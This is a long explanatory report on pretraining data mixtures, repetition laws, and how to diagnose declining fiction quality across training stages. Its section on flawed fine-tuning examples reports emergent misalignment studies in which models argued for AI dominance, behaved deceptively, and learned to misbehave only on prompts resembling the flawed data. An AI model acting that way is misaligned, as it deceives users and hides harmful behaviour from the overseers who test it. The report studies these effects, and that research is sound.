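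With 40 per cent code and 40 per cent web text, the code–web term lowers the predicted loss by 2.24 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 0.36. Diminishing returns alone produce negative pair terms, so this doesn't show that web text helps a model learn from code. The losses in the worked example come from an exponential law with no pair terms. The loss on code is 0.325 with only code and 0.484 with only web text, but an equal mixture gives 0.368, which is below their average of 0.404.

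The pair terms did improve predictions. For the 64 mixtures tested at 1 billion parameters, the rank correlation rose from 0.879 to 0.975, about as good as LightGBM's. But the fitted effects are for a single validation loss, so they don't show which combinations are best for fiction.

Mao and Du also propose replacing randomly drawn proxy mixtures with ones that mostly give each source a share of 0, 50 or 100 per cent, which makes the fitted model's terms easier to estimate. In simulations, this design ranked mixtures as well as the original with about a quarter fewer runs. However, the simulations assumed the fitted model was correct, and no one trained language models on the new mixtures. These mixtures are also very different from those developers use, so the savings might shrink if the loss behaves differently near realistic shares.

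### Why small runs can mislead at full scale

A short run may cover only part of a scarce source that the full run will repeat many times. The share of that source that works best in the short run can then be far too high for the full one. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, tested how much of the problem this explains.

The researchers mixed general web text, which never repeated, with either 117 million tokens of good Wikipedia articles or 120 million tokens of biomedical abstracts. The full runs used about 3.8 billion tokens. For each of five model sizes, from 30 million to 1.17 billion parameters, they varied the small collection's share of the mixture in steps of 5 percentage points and found the share that gave the lowest loss on unseen text from that collection. They then tried to predict that share from runs about one-sixteenth, one-eighth, one-quarter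 and one-half as long.

For the largest model, the best full-length mixture was 15 per cent Wikipedia and 85 per cent web text. Based on the shortest runs, the best choice would have been Wikipedia alone. Training only on Wikipedia meant two passes over the articles in a short run of 232 million tokens, but would have meant 32 in the full run.

The proposed fix is to shrink the scarce source along with the run. Dividing both the run's length and the source's size by 16 leaves the number of passes unchanged. The researchers compared this with the usual approach of fitting a trend to the best shares at several lengths:

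| Method, for the largest model and Wikipedia | Tokens per mixture, relative to the full run | Error in the predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest runs, full collection | 6% | 85 points |
| Trend over two lengths | 19% | 9 points |
| Trend over three lengths | 44% | 5 points |
| Trend over four lengths | 94% | 1 point |
| Shortest runs, collection reduced to match | 6% | 10 points |

Matching the number of passes over the data made the shortest runs about as accurate as a trend fitted to runs of two lengths, and used a third of the tokens. Each mixture needs its own runs, so testing ten would still use about 60 per cent as many tokens as one full run. Adding longer runs did not reliably improve the matched method, but the ordinary trend eventually became more accurate.

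The fix failed for the smallest model, raising the error from 25 points to 55. In the full run, that model did best with about 24 passes, while the two largest did best with about 5. The reduced collection probably left the smallest model with too little new text. When the mixture included both small collections, runs of two different lengths were enough to find the best shares for a 757-million-parameter model, but runs of a single length were not.

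Zhou and colleagues changed only the length of the run and kept the model the same size. Most proxy methods also use a smaller model, and Zhou and colleagues' results show that a small model can do best with far more repetition than a large one. Matching the number of passes therefore removes only part of the mismatch. Proxies may also err in the opposite direction and undervalue a rare source, since a small model may lack the capacity to learn it at all.

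### A law that accounts for repetition

Sedova and colleagues built repetition into a mixture law, using the more than 2,000 runs described earlier. Their law replaces the number of tokens read from a scarce source with a smaller effective number:

**effective tokens = size of the source × [1 + R × (1 − e^(−(passes − 1)/R))]**

The constant R, estimated from the runs, sets how quickly repeated text loses its value. Suppose R is 10 (an invented value) and the source is 25 billion tokens of books. Two passes count as about 49 billion tokens of new text, close to the full 50 billion. Twenty passes count as about 238 billion instead of 500 billion, and no number of passes can count as more than 275 billion.

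The law multiplies this effective number by the relative value of the scarce text and adds the tokens of ordinary text, which never repeat. It can then predict the loss on the scarce domain for different shares and model sizes. The researchers fitted it to small runs and found that it extrapolated to larger ones and accurately estimated the best number of passes.

Their runs also show why a team shouldn't simply copy the best share from a small run to a larger one. With 50 million tokens of German text, the best share was 9.5 per cent for a model with 101 million parameters and 1.9 per cent for one with 539 million. The larger model trained on about five times as many tokens in total, so both shares amount to roughly 20 passes over the German text.

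Like the matched runs, this law covers only loss on the scarce domain. A team could use it to find the share of books that gives the lowest loss on books, but it would need a separate law for code and another for general text to see how much that share raises loss on each.

### Predicting the effect on fiction

The team that wants more code could use these methods with a few changes. It should make novels a separate domain, since no method can set a share for novels while they are counted as web text. With four domains (code, web text, novels and everything else), the *Olmix* rule gives 15 proxy runs. At the proxy size used in *Olmix*, all 15 together need less than 2 per cent of the compute used to train one of the 1-billion-parameter test models.

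The random mixtures should include shares of fiction well above and below the current one. If the full run is 1 trillion tokens and each proxy run is 3 billion, the team should also reduce a collection of 25 billion book tokens to 75 million, so that a 5 per cent share of books means two passes over the collection in both the full and proxy runs.

The team should fit a separate law for held-out loss on novels and set a maximum for that loss, or a minimum share of fiction, before searching for the best mixture. This is safer than adding fiction to a long list of equally weighted tasks, where a mixture can score best overall despite doing worse on fiction, because of small gains on other tasks.

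Proxies this small can't write stories worth judging, so the laws can predict only the loss on novels. The team should therefore train larger models on two or three of the best mixtures, including one with extra fiction, and have readers compare their stories blind. The team shouldn't choose these mixtures based on small differences in predicted score. In the full-length runs by Zhou and colleagues, mixtures with 15 and 20 per cent Wikipedia had statistically indistinguishable losses on Wikipedia itself.

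## Finding out why a model's prose has got worse

The share of code in its training data is one of many possible reasons a new model writes worse than the one before it. The best controlled evidence so far points to post-training. Two studies from 2026 compared versions of a model that had the same pretraining, and both found clear differences in how they write. Nobody has published similar evidence tracing a released model's worse fiction to its share of code.

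However, the two studies measured different faults. Stories became more uniform in one, and sentences became harder to read in the other. These faults may have different causes, so the first step is to find out what readers are complaining about.

### The complaints about GPT-5.2 and newer models

In January 2026, users complained that the prose of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with that of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released in February 2025. Sam Altman, its chief executive, responded at a meeting with developers, "I think we just screwed that up." According to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*, he said OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another".

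Altman described priorities. He did not blame the share of code in pretraining or any particular stage of training, so his answer is consistent with almost every explanation of the decline. It does show that OpenAI accepted the complaint.

In the Winter 2027 edition of Y Combinator's *Requests for Startups*, a list of ideas that the investment firm wants founders to pursue, Jared Friedman writes that models have got worse at writing as they have got better at coding and mathematics, because the rewards that improve code "actively flatten voice and style". Friedman is an investor, and he gives no evidence for this claim. He also writes that the major labs will always put coding ahead of style if they have to choose. That is a separate explanation, since a model can write poorly because its lab ignored style, even if the coding rewards did no harm.

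The newest models get mixed reviews. Zhang (2026), in *深度实测 GPT-6.2*, a hands-on test for the Chinese technology site ifanr, praised GPT-6.2 Astra's 3D modelling, games and web design but found it weak at writing and communication. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes the feedback on Astra as mostly negative, although the main complaint is that it misjudges what users want. Altman has said OpenAI has more work to do to make these models "nice to work with". The section headings of OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* cover professional documents, computer use, code and security, but not prose style.

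Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 seems to write better prose than its predecessor, Opus 5. Franzen (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*, reports an analysis by the marketing agency Graphite, which compared articles by ten models with human articles on 9,974 matched topics. On a measure of how much a model's word use differs from that of the human writers, Opus 5.5 scored 0.052 and Opus 5 scored 0.064. Opus 5.5 still used 2,548 words, phrases and sentence patterns at least twice as often as the human writers did. The analysis covered articles, so the result may not apply to stories.

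A model's prose can also seem to get worse when it hasn't, because its code has improved much more. In *Fable is good*, the novelist Robin Sloan reports that Claude Fable adapts easily to the odd way he organises his code but can't match his prose. He points out that even an unusual piece of JavaScript involves far fewer choices than a paragraph does.

### Six explanations and how to tell them apart

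Each explanation predicts something that the others do not, at least when it is the main cause:

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Too much code or too few books in pretraining | The new base model predicts unseen novels worse than the old one, even thousands of tokens into a book |
| Post-training in general | The two base models are equally good, and the decline appears during supervised fine-tuning or preference training |
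| Rewards for checkable answers | The decline appears during reinforcement learning and grows as that training continues |
| Safety training | Stories about violence, sex or cruelty get worse, but stories about harmless subjects do not |
| Neglect | A modest amount of training on good writing repairs the prose without making the model worse at coding |
| Readers tiring of familiar habits | Readers who have seen little AI writing rate the new model's stories as highly as the old one's |

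Several of these explanations can be true at once. For example, a company that neglects writing is also unlikely to notice if its coding rewards are damaging the model's prose.

A general criticism of post-training is that it narrows what a model writes. In *Generative AI mode collapse*, Gwern describes a severe loss of diversity after preference training, which makes a model's outputs sound alike. This could happen even to a model that was never trained on code.

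Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid* attributes mediocre prose to neglect. Companies do not optimise their leading products for good writing, and as models do more work as agents, people will never read most of the text they produce. Good writing also takes time to appreciate, and many users want a quick answer. If neglect is the whole problem, it should be fairly easy to fix, and fine-tuning on good books does seem to help. But if the rewards for coding actively harm prose, a company may have to give up some coding performance to improve it.

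Readers' fatigue is harder to rule out, because it can set in without any change in the model. Every's *I tried the AI model built to fix AI writing* compares reading AI prose to listening to a guitarist who plays the same solo in every song. The first few pieces seem competent, if a little boring. After many more, the reader starts to notice the repeated groups of three and the short closing sentences, and eventually stops taking in the content.

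*Problems with AI prose* describes a small quiz that fits this account, a blind comparison of human and AI writing across five excerpts. Its author strongly preferred the human version every time, but four friends and acquaintances preferred it three, three, three and four times, or 13 out of 20. People choosing at random would pick the human version at least that often about 13 per cent of the time. The quiz is far too small to show that readers can't tell the difference, but it does show how someone who has grown to dislike a model's habits might see a serious decline where other readers see nothing wrong.

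### A coding model that wrote poems

A large share of code in the training data doesn't necessarily make a model's writing flat. OpenAI built code-davinci-002 for programming, but it also wrote the poems in *I Am Code*, a book published in 2023 by Brent Katz, Josh Morgenthau and Simon Rich. It was a base model, without the post-training that turned its relatives into ChatGPT.

Many of the poems are dark and strange, and several describe the model's supposed feelings about its human creators. The editors called code-davinci-002 "raw and unhinged" compared with ChatGPT. Pulitzer Prize-winning poet Sharon Olds said the poems were good enough to get the model waitlisted for a master's programme in creative writing.

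This is a counterexample to the strongest version of the pretraining explanation. A model can train on a lot of code and still write poems that an accomplished poet takes seriously. The contrast with ChatGPT also suggests that post-training matters, although the two models differed in other ways.

The case doesn't rule out that code made the model's poems worse. OpenAI never disclosed how much of the training data was code, and there is no matching model trained without code to compare it with. The editors also chose which poems to publish, and they told the model which ones they liked best before asking for more in the same style. The book therefore shows some of the model's best work, while users usually complain about a new model's typical work.

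Poems are also an easy test in some respects. A short poem needs no plot or consistent characters, and readers may mistake an unsettling tone for originality. Some of the model's poems repeat one line many times, a common fault in base models that can look deliberate in verse. The editors explicitly asked for poems, so the book is little evidence of whether code changes a model's default style when the request is vague. OpenAI withdrew general access to the model in March 2023, which makes it hard to run a better test.

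### Where stories become more uniform

*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers much stronger evidence about post-training. It compares four checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model: the base model and the versions after supervised fine-tuning, preference training, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. All four share the same pretraining, so the pretraining mixture can't explain any differences between them.

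The researchers used human-written stories from three sources: 3,023 from *The New Yorker*, 230 written to set prompts in workshops, and 100 from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish. They cut each story at four points, from 40 to 90 per cent of the way through, and had each checkpoint write five continuations from each point. They compared these continuations with the author's own in three ways.

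The first comparison concerns how a story moves between topics. An author may stay with one subject for several sentences and then jump to another. The researchers used a language model to represent the meaning of each sentence as a list of numbers, measured the distance between neighbouring sentences, and calculated how much those distances varied:

**variation in topic jumps = standard deviation of the distances ÷ average distance**

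For emotion, a classifier gave each sentence one label. The researchers grouped anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust as "conflict", and confusion, curiosity, realisation and surprise as "surprise or curiosity". For style, they used a model that represents how a text is written rather than what it is about, and measured how much style varied from story to story. The results for *The New Yorker* were:

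| Measure | Human authors | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in topic jumps | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Sentences showing conflict | 20.0% | 46.7% | 10.6% | 8.4% | 7.7% |
| Sentences showing surprise or curiosity | 21.0% | 32.5% | 26.0% | 13.6% | 13.0% |
| Neutral sentences | 28.7% | 13.2% | 35.0% | 43.1% | 45.1% |
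| Variety of style between stories (human = 1) | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

By the end of post-training, the stories contained less conflict and surprise than human stories and varied about half as much in style. The distance from one topic to the next also varied less, though it was slightly larger on average, at 1.167 against 1.133 in human stories.

The combined share of sentences with conflict, surprise or curiosity fell from 79.2 per cent in the base model to 36.6 after supervised fine-tuning, 22.0 after preference training and 20.7 after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore accounts for only about 2 per cent of the fall, and it added nothing to it in the smaller OLMo model that Nik Khah and Bahreini tested.

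#### How much the first step really changed

The drop between the base model and the fine-tuned one is partly an effect of the prompt. The base model received only the beginning of the story, while the others also received an instruction to continue it. Li and colleagues reran the base model with the same instruction placed before the story as plain text. For *The New Yorker*, this alone cut the variety of style from 3.02 times the human level to 0.70 times. (These figures differ from those in the table because they use a separately calculated scale.) Emotion changed less, with conflict, surprise and curiosity falling from 79.0 to 68.9 per cent, and the variation in topic jumps rose slightly.

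The effect of preference training is more certain, because the models before and after it received the same instruction. The five continuations a model wrote for the same opening also became much more alike at this stage. Their variance in style fell from 83 per cent of the base model's level to 37 per cent. Some readers may therefore be tiring of the model's prose because it really is less varied than it could be.

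This does not mean that the base model writes better. Its continuations averaged about six sentences, compared with 55 for the human authors, and nearly half of its sentences showed conflict. Supervised fine-tuning brought the total for conflict, surprise and curiosity close to the human level of 41.0 per cent, and preference training then reduced it to well below that level.

#### Professional fiction changed most

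The share of sentences with conflict, surprise or curiosity varied by 17.8 percentage points between human stories from the three sources, but by only 3.3 points between the finished model's continuations of them. The human and model shares differed by about 20 points for *The New Yorker* and by 6 or 7 points for the other two sources. A team that compares its model only with amateur stories could therefore miss most of the problem.

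Models from three other families changed in the same direction. For all three sources of stories, the finished assistant versions of Qwen2.5-32B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B wrote stories with less conflict, surprise and curiosity than their base models did. Li and colleagues compared only the first and last versions of these models, so they can't tell which training stage caused the change.

#### What could have caused it

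The emotion labels are some evidence against the idea that safety training made the OLMo model avoid everything unpleasant. Anger fell, but in *The New Yorker* continuations fear and nervousness ended at 10.3 per cent of sentences, compared with 8.0 in the human stories, and sadness and loss at 10.9, compared with 8.6. Training for politeness may still have had the narrower effect of making characters less likely to argue.

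Li and colleagues did not examine the post-training data, so they can't say which examples or rewards caused the changes. They cite Hamilton and Mimno, who traced recurring names, settings and professions in AI stories to preference data rather than pretraining data.

The result also doesn't rule out reinforcement learning as a cause of worse prose in other models. Here it was the last stage of training, and the stories were already fairly uniform when it began. Other models, such as Beam, may go through much more of it, and a longer run with different rewards could do more damage.

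No readers took part in the study. The measures show that the stories became more alike and more even. Many people would call that flat, but some may prefer a calm, consistent story, and an editor might consider part of the change an improvement. However, the finished model moved furthest from *The New Yorker*, the only source that professional editors had selected.

### Why newer models are harder to read

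Users who call prose "unwieldy" and "hard to read" may be describing a different fault. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, counted constructions that earlier psychological research had linked to slow or difficult reading. They used seven measures:

| Measure | Example or explanation |
|---|---|
| Clauses that leave out "that" or "which" | "The book the professor wrote" |
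| Nouns used as verbs | "Calendar it" |
| Things as the subjects of verbs that normally need a person or animal | "This asymmetry bites" |
| Three or more nouns in a row | "Summer park district classes" |
| Distance between related words | A subject separated from its verb by a long phrase |
| Unusual word pairs | Pairs that never occur in a reference collection |
| Unpredictable wording | Words that are hard to guess from the two before them |

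Most of these save words. "Calendar it", for instance, is shorter than "put it in your calendar", but the reader has to do more work.

The study covered 14 models. Nine were at or near the frontier: four Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.6, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The other five were small open models, two from Llama 3.1 and three from Olmo 3. Clark and colleagues collected 120 casual conversations, 45 coding sessions and 980 essays. Base models can't hold a conversation, so they wrote only essays. The coding sessions used only the nine larger models.

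A model might use an unusual construction because it is needed to describe the subject. To test this, the researchers used another model to translate every sentence into Japanese and back into English. This keeps most of the meaning but replaces the wording. If a construction becomes rarer after translation, there was probably a simpler way to say the same thing.

For nearly all the frontier models, the round trip made unusual word pairs and unpredictable wording less common. It also generally reduced the use of nouns as verbs, descriptions of things acting like people, and clauses that omit "that". Clauses with "that" or "which" became more common, so the models seem to have been leaving out optional words. The effects were smaller in essays than in conversations and coding sessions. Clark and colleagues suggest that long exchanges may encourage compression.

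Comparisons with human writing support part of this result. All nine larger models used more unusual word pairs than good student essays, and they more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living one. In conversation, most of them also put related words further apart, stacked more nouns and used more clauses without "that" than film and television subtitles do. Subtitles are an easy baseline to exceed, though, because screen dialogue is usually simpler than written advice about mortgages or dogs.

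#### The pattern within one family

The Olmo models are the most useful for finding a cause because they share a base model. The original text and the round trip differed little for the base model, more for the version trained to follow instructions, and most for Olmo Think, the version trained to reason. Olmo Think's differences were as large as the frontier models'.

This is consistent with the idea that training for reasoning makes prose harder to read, but it doesn't isolate the effect of checkable rewards, because the instruction-following and reasoning versions differ in their fine-tuning examples and preference data as well as their reinforcement learning. Only essays allow a comparison with the base model, and they come from one model size.

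Translation also tends to replace rare wording with common wording. It would probably change a good novelist's sentences too, so unusual word pairs alone don't show that the writing is bad. Clark and colleagues measured features associated with difficulty, not difficulty itself, because they did not ask people to read the texts.

#### Opus 5.5 reversed the trend

Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5, meaning its writing had fewer difficult features, in 19 of 21 comparisons (seven measures in each of three settings). The 95 per cent confidence intervals did not overlap in eight of the comparisons. Graphite's comparison of word use is consistent with this result.

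A newer flagship model therefore doesn't have to be harder to read than the last one. Anthropic has not published the data mixture of either model, so we can't tell whether the company changed the pretraining, the preference data, the rewards or something else. An improvement on these measures also doesn't show that the model's stories became less uniform.

### What happens when training rewards short answers

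Clark and colleagues suspected that post-training for mathematics and code makes models compress their language, because this training rewards correct answers whether or not they are clear, and long answers use up limited space. They tested one part of this idea on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

The model received a structured description of an event and had to write one sentence about it. For example, if a man mails a book to some children, both "He mailed the kids a book" and "He mailed a book to the kids" are correct, but the first is one token shorter. A program checked the answer and gave a correct sentence in the right format 1 point, minus a fixed penalty for every token.

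The researchers tried penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 points per token. They ran each setting with and without a KL penalty, a second term in the reward that discourages the model from moving away from its original behavior. With three random seeds for each combination, this came to 24 runs.

When two phrasings are equally correct, the best policy under these rewards follows a short formula:

**new odds of the shorter phrasing = old odds × e^(length penalty × tokens saved ÷ strength of the KL penalty)**

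Clark and colleagues set the strength of the KL penalty to 0.04. If the original model chose each phrasing half the time, and the shorter one saves one token, the formula gives these results:

| Length penalty per token | Chance of the shorter phrasing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 56% |
| 0.03 | 68% |
| 0.1 | 92% |

A penalty of a tenth of a point is enough to make the model leave out an optional word almost every time. Without the KL penalty, nothing offsets this preference, and it keeps growing for as long as training lasts.

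The results largely matched the formula. With the KL penalty, the model's preference for shorter phrasings rose gradually as the length penalty increased. Without it, even the smallest length penalty made the model choose the shorter form almost always in every run, and over 98 per cent of the time for the two constructions with an optional "that". People choose between these forms according to context, and are more likely to keep "that", for example, when the words after it are hard to predict.

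#### Limited transfer to other constructions

The model easily extended the habit to similar constructions that were not in the training data, leaving out "that" in phrases such as "was sure that the door was locked" and "spoke slowly so that we could follow".

It spread much less to unrelated ones. Clark and colleagues tested four, and only one shifted, from "the roof of the old house" towards "the old house's roof", and only in runs without the KL penalty. The model did not start replacing passive sentences with shorter active ones, or "in order to" with "to". It already preferred "all the cookies" to "all of the cookies", so that preference had little room to grow.

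This is direct evidence that a reward for brevity can change grammar, even though nobody instructed the model to write densely. But it doesn't confirm Y Combinator's claim that the rewards for good code are to blame, because the runs without a length penalty also rewarded checkable answers and produced no consistent preference. Without the KL penalty, some of those runs ended up never using the shorter form and others always used it, depending on the seed. Checkable rewards seem to have let the style drift, and the length penalty seems to have pushed it toward the shorter form.

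We also don't know how far the result extends to a large model writing fiction. The experiment used single sentences, and the habit mostly stayed within closely related constructions. OpenAI advertises that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol need fewer output tokens, but it has not said whether it used this kind of penalty.

### Diagnosing a decline with access to the checkpoints

The team that raised its share of code from 15 to 40 per cent has its old and new models and the checkpoints from each stage of training. It can look for the cause in five steps, leaving the most expensive until last.

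1. **Confirm the decline.** Give both assistants the same requests with the same sampling settings, and ask people to compare the stories blind. Include some readers who rarely use AI, and show them batches of stories as well as single ones. If only regular users prefer the old model, fatigue is a likely cause. The team should also check whether anyone changed the hidden instructions that the product adds to each request.

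2. **Describe the fault.** Sort the complaints into dense sentences, uniform stories, refusals and factual or logical mistakes. Dense sentences point towards rewards for brevity, uniform stories towards preference training, and refusals towards safety training. These are only leads, since more than one stage can produce each fault.

3. **Compare the base models.** Measure their loss on unseen novels near the beginning and deep into each book, and have readers compare their continuations of human stories. If the new base model is clearly worse, the team should investigate the code, the lost books and any new filter with matched training runs. If it is no worse, the pretraining mixture is unlikely to be the main cause.

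4. **Follow the new model through post-training.** Generate stories from every checkpoint with the same requests, and find the stage at which the fault appears. The base model should receive the instruction as plain text, because the instruction alone can change its style considerably. Saved checkpoints from within the reinforcement learning run are useful too, since a fault that grows steadily during the run is stronger evidence than a difference between its two ends.

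5. **Repeat the suspect stage with one change.** If the fault appears during reinforcement learning, start again from the checkpoint before it and run short versions with and without the length penalty, then with and without the coding tasks. If it appears during preference training, remove the pairs that favour short or bland answers. Restoring the prose by changing one ingredient is much better evidence than finding that the fault and the ingredient arrived together.

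The third and fourth steps can miss an effect that appears only when a particular base model meets a particular kind of post-training. To check for this, the team can apply the old post-training to the new base model and the new post-training to the old one. Suppose readers then score the four assistants' stories out of 10, with these invented results:

| Base model | Old post-training | New post-training |
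|---|---|---|
| Old (15% code) | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| New (40% code) | 6.2 | 5.3 |

The new post-training lowers the score by 0.9 points with either base model, and the new base model lowers it by 0.2 points with either kind of post-training. Returning to the old data mixture would recover less than a fifth of the decline and would require repeating all of pretraining. If the last score had been 4.3 instead of 5.3, the two changes together would have lowered the score by more than the sum of their separate effects, and the team would have to study the combination.

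### Diagnosing a decline with only the finished model

Someone outside the company can't compare checkpoints, so they have to work by ruling out explanations. The first step is again to confirm the decline. If the old model is still available, they can give both models the same requests through the developer interface, which usually avoids the chat product's hidden instructions. Otherwise, they can use saved stories from the old model, unless only the best were kept. Ten stories per request are more informative than one, because uniformity is visible only across several stories.

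The next test is whether a clearer request helps. An outsider can ask for a story in one line, then specify the voice, pace and sentence length, then supply several thousand words of a human story for the model to continue. If the prose improves a lot, the model still has much of the ability, and the main problem is its default style. If it doesn't improve, that doesn't prove pretraining damaged the ability. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the finished model still wrote flattened continuations when given 90 per cent of a *New Yorker* story.

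Requesting pairs of stories that share a structure but differ in subject can reveal the influence of safety training. For example, one story might have two sisters quarrelling over a recipe and the other two sisters quarrelling over a killing. If only the darker stories become vague or moralising, safety training is a plausible cause. If the conflict disappears from both kinds, the cause is probably broader.

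Counting a few habits can make a vague complaint more precise. An outsider could count missing "that"s and strings of nouns at the start and end of a long conversation, because compression may increase as it continues. The counts have to be compared with human writing of the same genre. Dolan (2026), in *One of AI's most annoying writing habits has a 2,000-year-old history*, reports on a preprint about sentences that deny one thing to assert something grander. The preprint found early signs that models overuse this device in some genres and underuse it in others, so a count from advertisements would be a poor guide to fiction.

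If the company has released the base model, as developers of open models often do, the outsider can test it too and separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training. The outsider can't do this with a closed model. Good stories from it would show that the share of code had not ruined its fiction, but bad ones could come from any stage of training. An outsider who has done all these tests may be able to say that the decline is real, that it affects ordinary subjects, and that clearer requests don't fix it. Those findings would make fatigue, safety training and a changed default style less likely explanations, but the cause could still be preference training, coding rewards, neglect or too much code in pretraining.

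## Mixing fine-tuning data and adding fiction back

If an assistant's stories have got worse, its developers may be able to improve them by training the model further on good fiction, which takes far less compute than repeating pretraining. Several groups have improved models' writing this way, using from 1,665 examples to 50 billion tokens. But they rarely checked whether their models had got worse at programming or mathematics, so a team with a programming assistant would have to test that itself.

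### Why a small dataset can have a large effect

*COIG-Writer* (2025), a study of Chinese creative writing, fine-tuned one model on 1,665 examples. The training updated the weights only about 156 times (three passes in batches of 32), but afterwards the model answered 12 per cent of English requests in Chinese.

Fine-tuning has such large effects partly because it comes last, so no later training undoes it. The examples also push the model in a consistent direction. Pretraining text includes novels, manuals and advertisements, but very little of it shows how to respond to a request for a story. In a fine-tuning set of a thousand such requests, each one is followed by the desired kind of story.

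The model also doesn't usually have to learn the new behaviour from scratch. If it learned to write tense dialogue from novels during pretraining, fine-tuning only has to make tense dialogue more likely when a user asks for a story. For the same reason, a few thousand fine-tuning examples probably can't make up for a large number of books missing from pretraining. Some effects of the pretraining mixture persist after fine-tuning, as Fan and colleagues found for everyday scenes.

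The ratio of specialist to general examples matters because training lowers the average loss over both:

**average loss = share of fiction × loss on fiction + share of general examples × loss on general examples**

If every example is fiction, the second term disappears, so a change to the weights that improves the stories but ruins the model's Python doesn't raise the loss. With general examples in the mix, the same change raises the loss on them, so training favours changes that affect only the stories. This protection covers only what the general examples contain, so ten thousand polite conversations would do little to protect the model's Python.

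A ratio of examples can also differ a lot from the ratio of tokens. If each story is three times as long as a typical general example, a mix of one story to twelve general examples is one to four in tokens.

### Code and mathematics in fine-tuning

Specialist data can help with other tasks. Waheed and colleagues, who studied which properties of code are useful, also tested whether fine-tuning on code helps at all. They built one set of 120,000 programming instructions with answers and another of 120,000 instructions in ordinary language. They compared four versions of each of 14 models: the original, one fine-tuned on code, one fine-tuned on ordinary language, and one fine-tuned on equal parts of both.

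One or the other of the two versions with code did best on 64 per cent of the language tasks, 86 per cent of the tasks in mathematics and code understanding, and all of the programming tasks. Two of the four versions included code, so one of them would come top about half the time by chance, which makes the advantage on language tasks modest. Those tasks covered common sense, school science, logic and following instructions, and none involved writing a story.

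The choice of programming language made a small difference. Models fine-tuned only on Python often did best on language tasks, perhaps because Python looks most like ordinary English. Those fine-tuned on Java or Rust were often among the best at mathematics.

For mathematics, the training method seems to matter more than the subject. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested how well models trained to solve mathematical problems did at other kinds of reasoning, conversational question answering and instruction following. Across model families and sizes, models trained with reinforcement learning carried their gains over to other tasks much better than models trained with supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models often lost earlier abilities during the later training, which is called *catastrophic forgetting*.

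A likely reason is that supervised fine-tuning makes a model imitate answers that someone else wrote, including their style. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers, which are closer to how it already writes.

This is some evidence against the idea that rewards for mathematics damage everything else. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning leaves prose unharmed, because a model can keep answering questions correctly while its stories become flatter. But it does suggest that a team teaching mathematics by supervised fine-tuning should be especially careful to keep other data in the mix.

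### When flawed examples change unrelated answers

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws without warning the user. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) recounts that the models later argued for AI dominance, gave unsafe advice and behaved deceptively when asked about unrelated subjects. Researchers call this effect of narrow fine-tuning *emergent misalignment*.

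In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the flaws in the fine-tuning examples mattered more than their subject. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on matching sets of good and bad examples, with three random seeds for each set of advice. Bad advice in several fields, with no code, produced broad misalignment, while good advice and secure code did not.

The researchers also fine-tuned "helpful-only" models, which had not learned to refuse harmful requests, on bad advice. These models became misaligned too, so the effect doesn't depend on fine-tuning removing a model's refusals. After fine-tuning on data that people had written naturally, broad misalignment appeared only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent.

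The amount of flawed data needed to misalign a model depends on the question and the prompt, so a team can't rely on a single safe percentage. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on Betley and colleagues' insecure code mixed with examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. When the prompt set up a coding task, a larger fraction of insecure code led to more misaligned answers overall. For some questions, though, misalignment was worst at an intermediate fraction, and for others it appeared suddenly above a threshold.

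The study also argues that common remedies, including mixing in good data, can hide the problem instead of removing it. The model then behaves well on ordinary prompts but misbehaves when a prompt resembles the flawed examples. General data protects a model by teaching it to behave differently in different contexts. This is useful for limiting a novelist's style to requests for stories, but it is dangerous if the model learns to misbehave only when asked for code.

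The damage can be quick to reverse, at least on the surface. In OpenAI's study, 200 good examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. Given the later result, a team should test such a repair with prompts that resemble the original flawed data.

Good fiction also contains liars, murderers and bad advice. Training on it is probably less risky than training on the data in these experiments, because a reader who asks for a story about a poisoner gets what they asked for, unlike a patient who gets bad medical advice. But this is a guess, and a team that adds dark fiction should test for misalignment afterwards.

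### How much general data creative examples need

*COIG-Writer* offers the most direct evidence on the ratio. University students built its examples from published Chinese texts in 51 genres, from advertisements to martial-arts novels. They worked backwards from each text to write a request that could have led to it and an account of the creative decisions behind it. The fine-tuned model learned to produce the reasoning first and then the text.

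The researchers fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same 1,665 creative examples and different numbers of general ones, half in Chinese and half in English. They also trained a baseline model on 20,000 general examples and no creative ones. Four graduate-level judges compared the models' answers to 204 Chinese and 353 English requests, without knowing which model had written each answer.

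| General examples added | Creative examples in an average batch of 32 | Wins against the baseline, Chinese | Wins against the baseline, English | English requests answered in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 35.8% | 23.5% | 12.2% |
| 2,000 | 14.5 | 42.2% | 30.0% | 1.7% |
| 10,000 | 4.6 | 50.0% | 42.2% | 1.4% |
| 20,000 | 2.5 | 62.7% | 46.5% | 1.1% |

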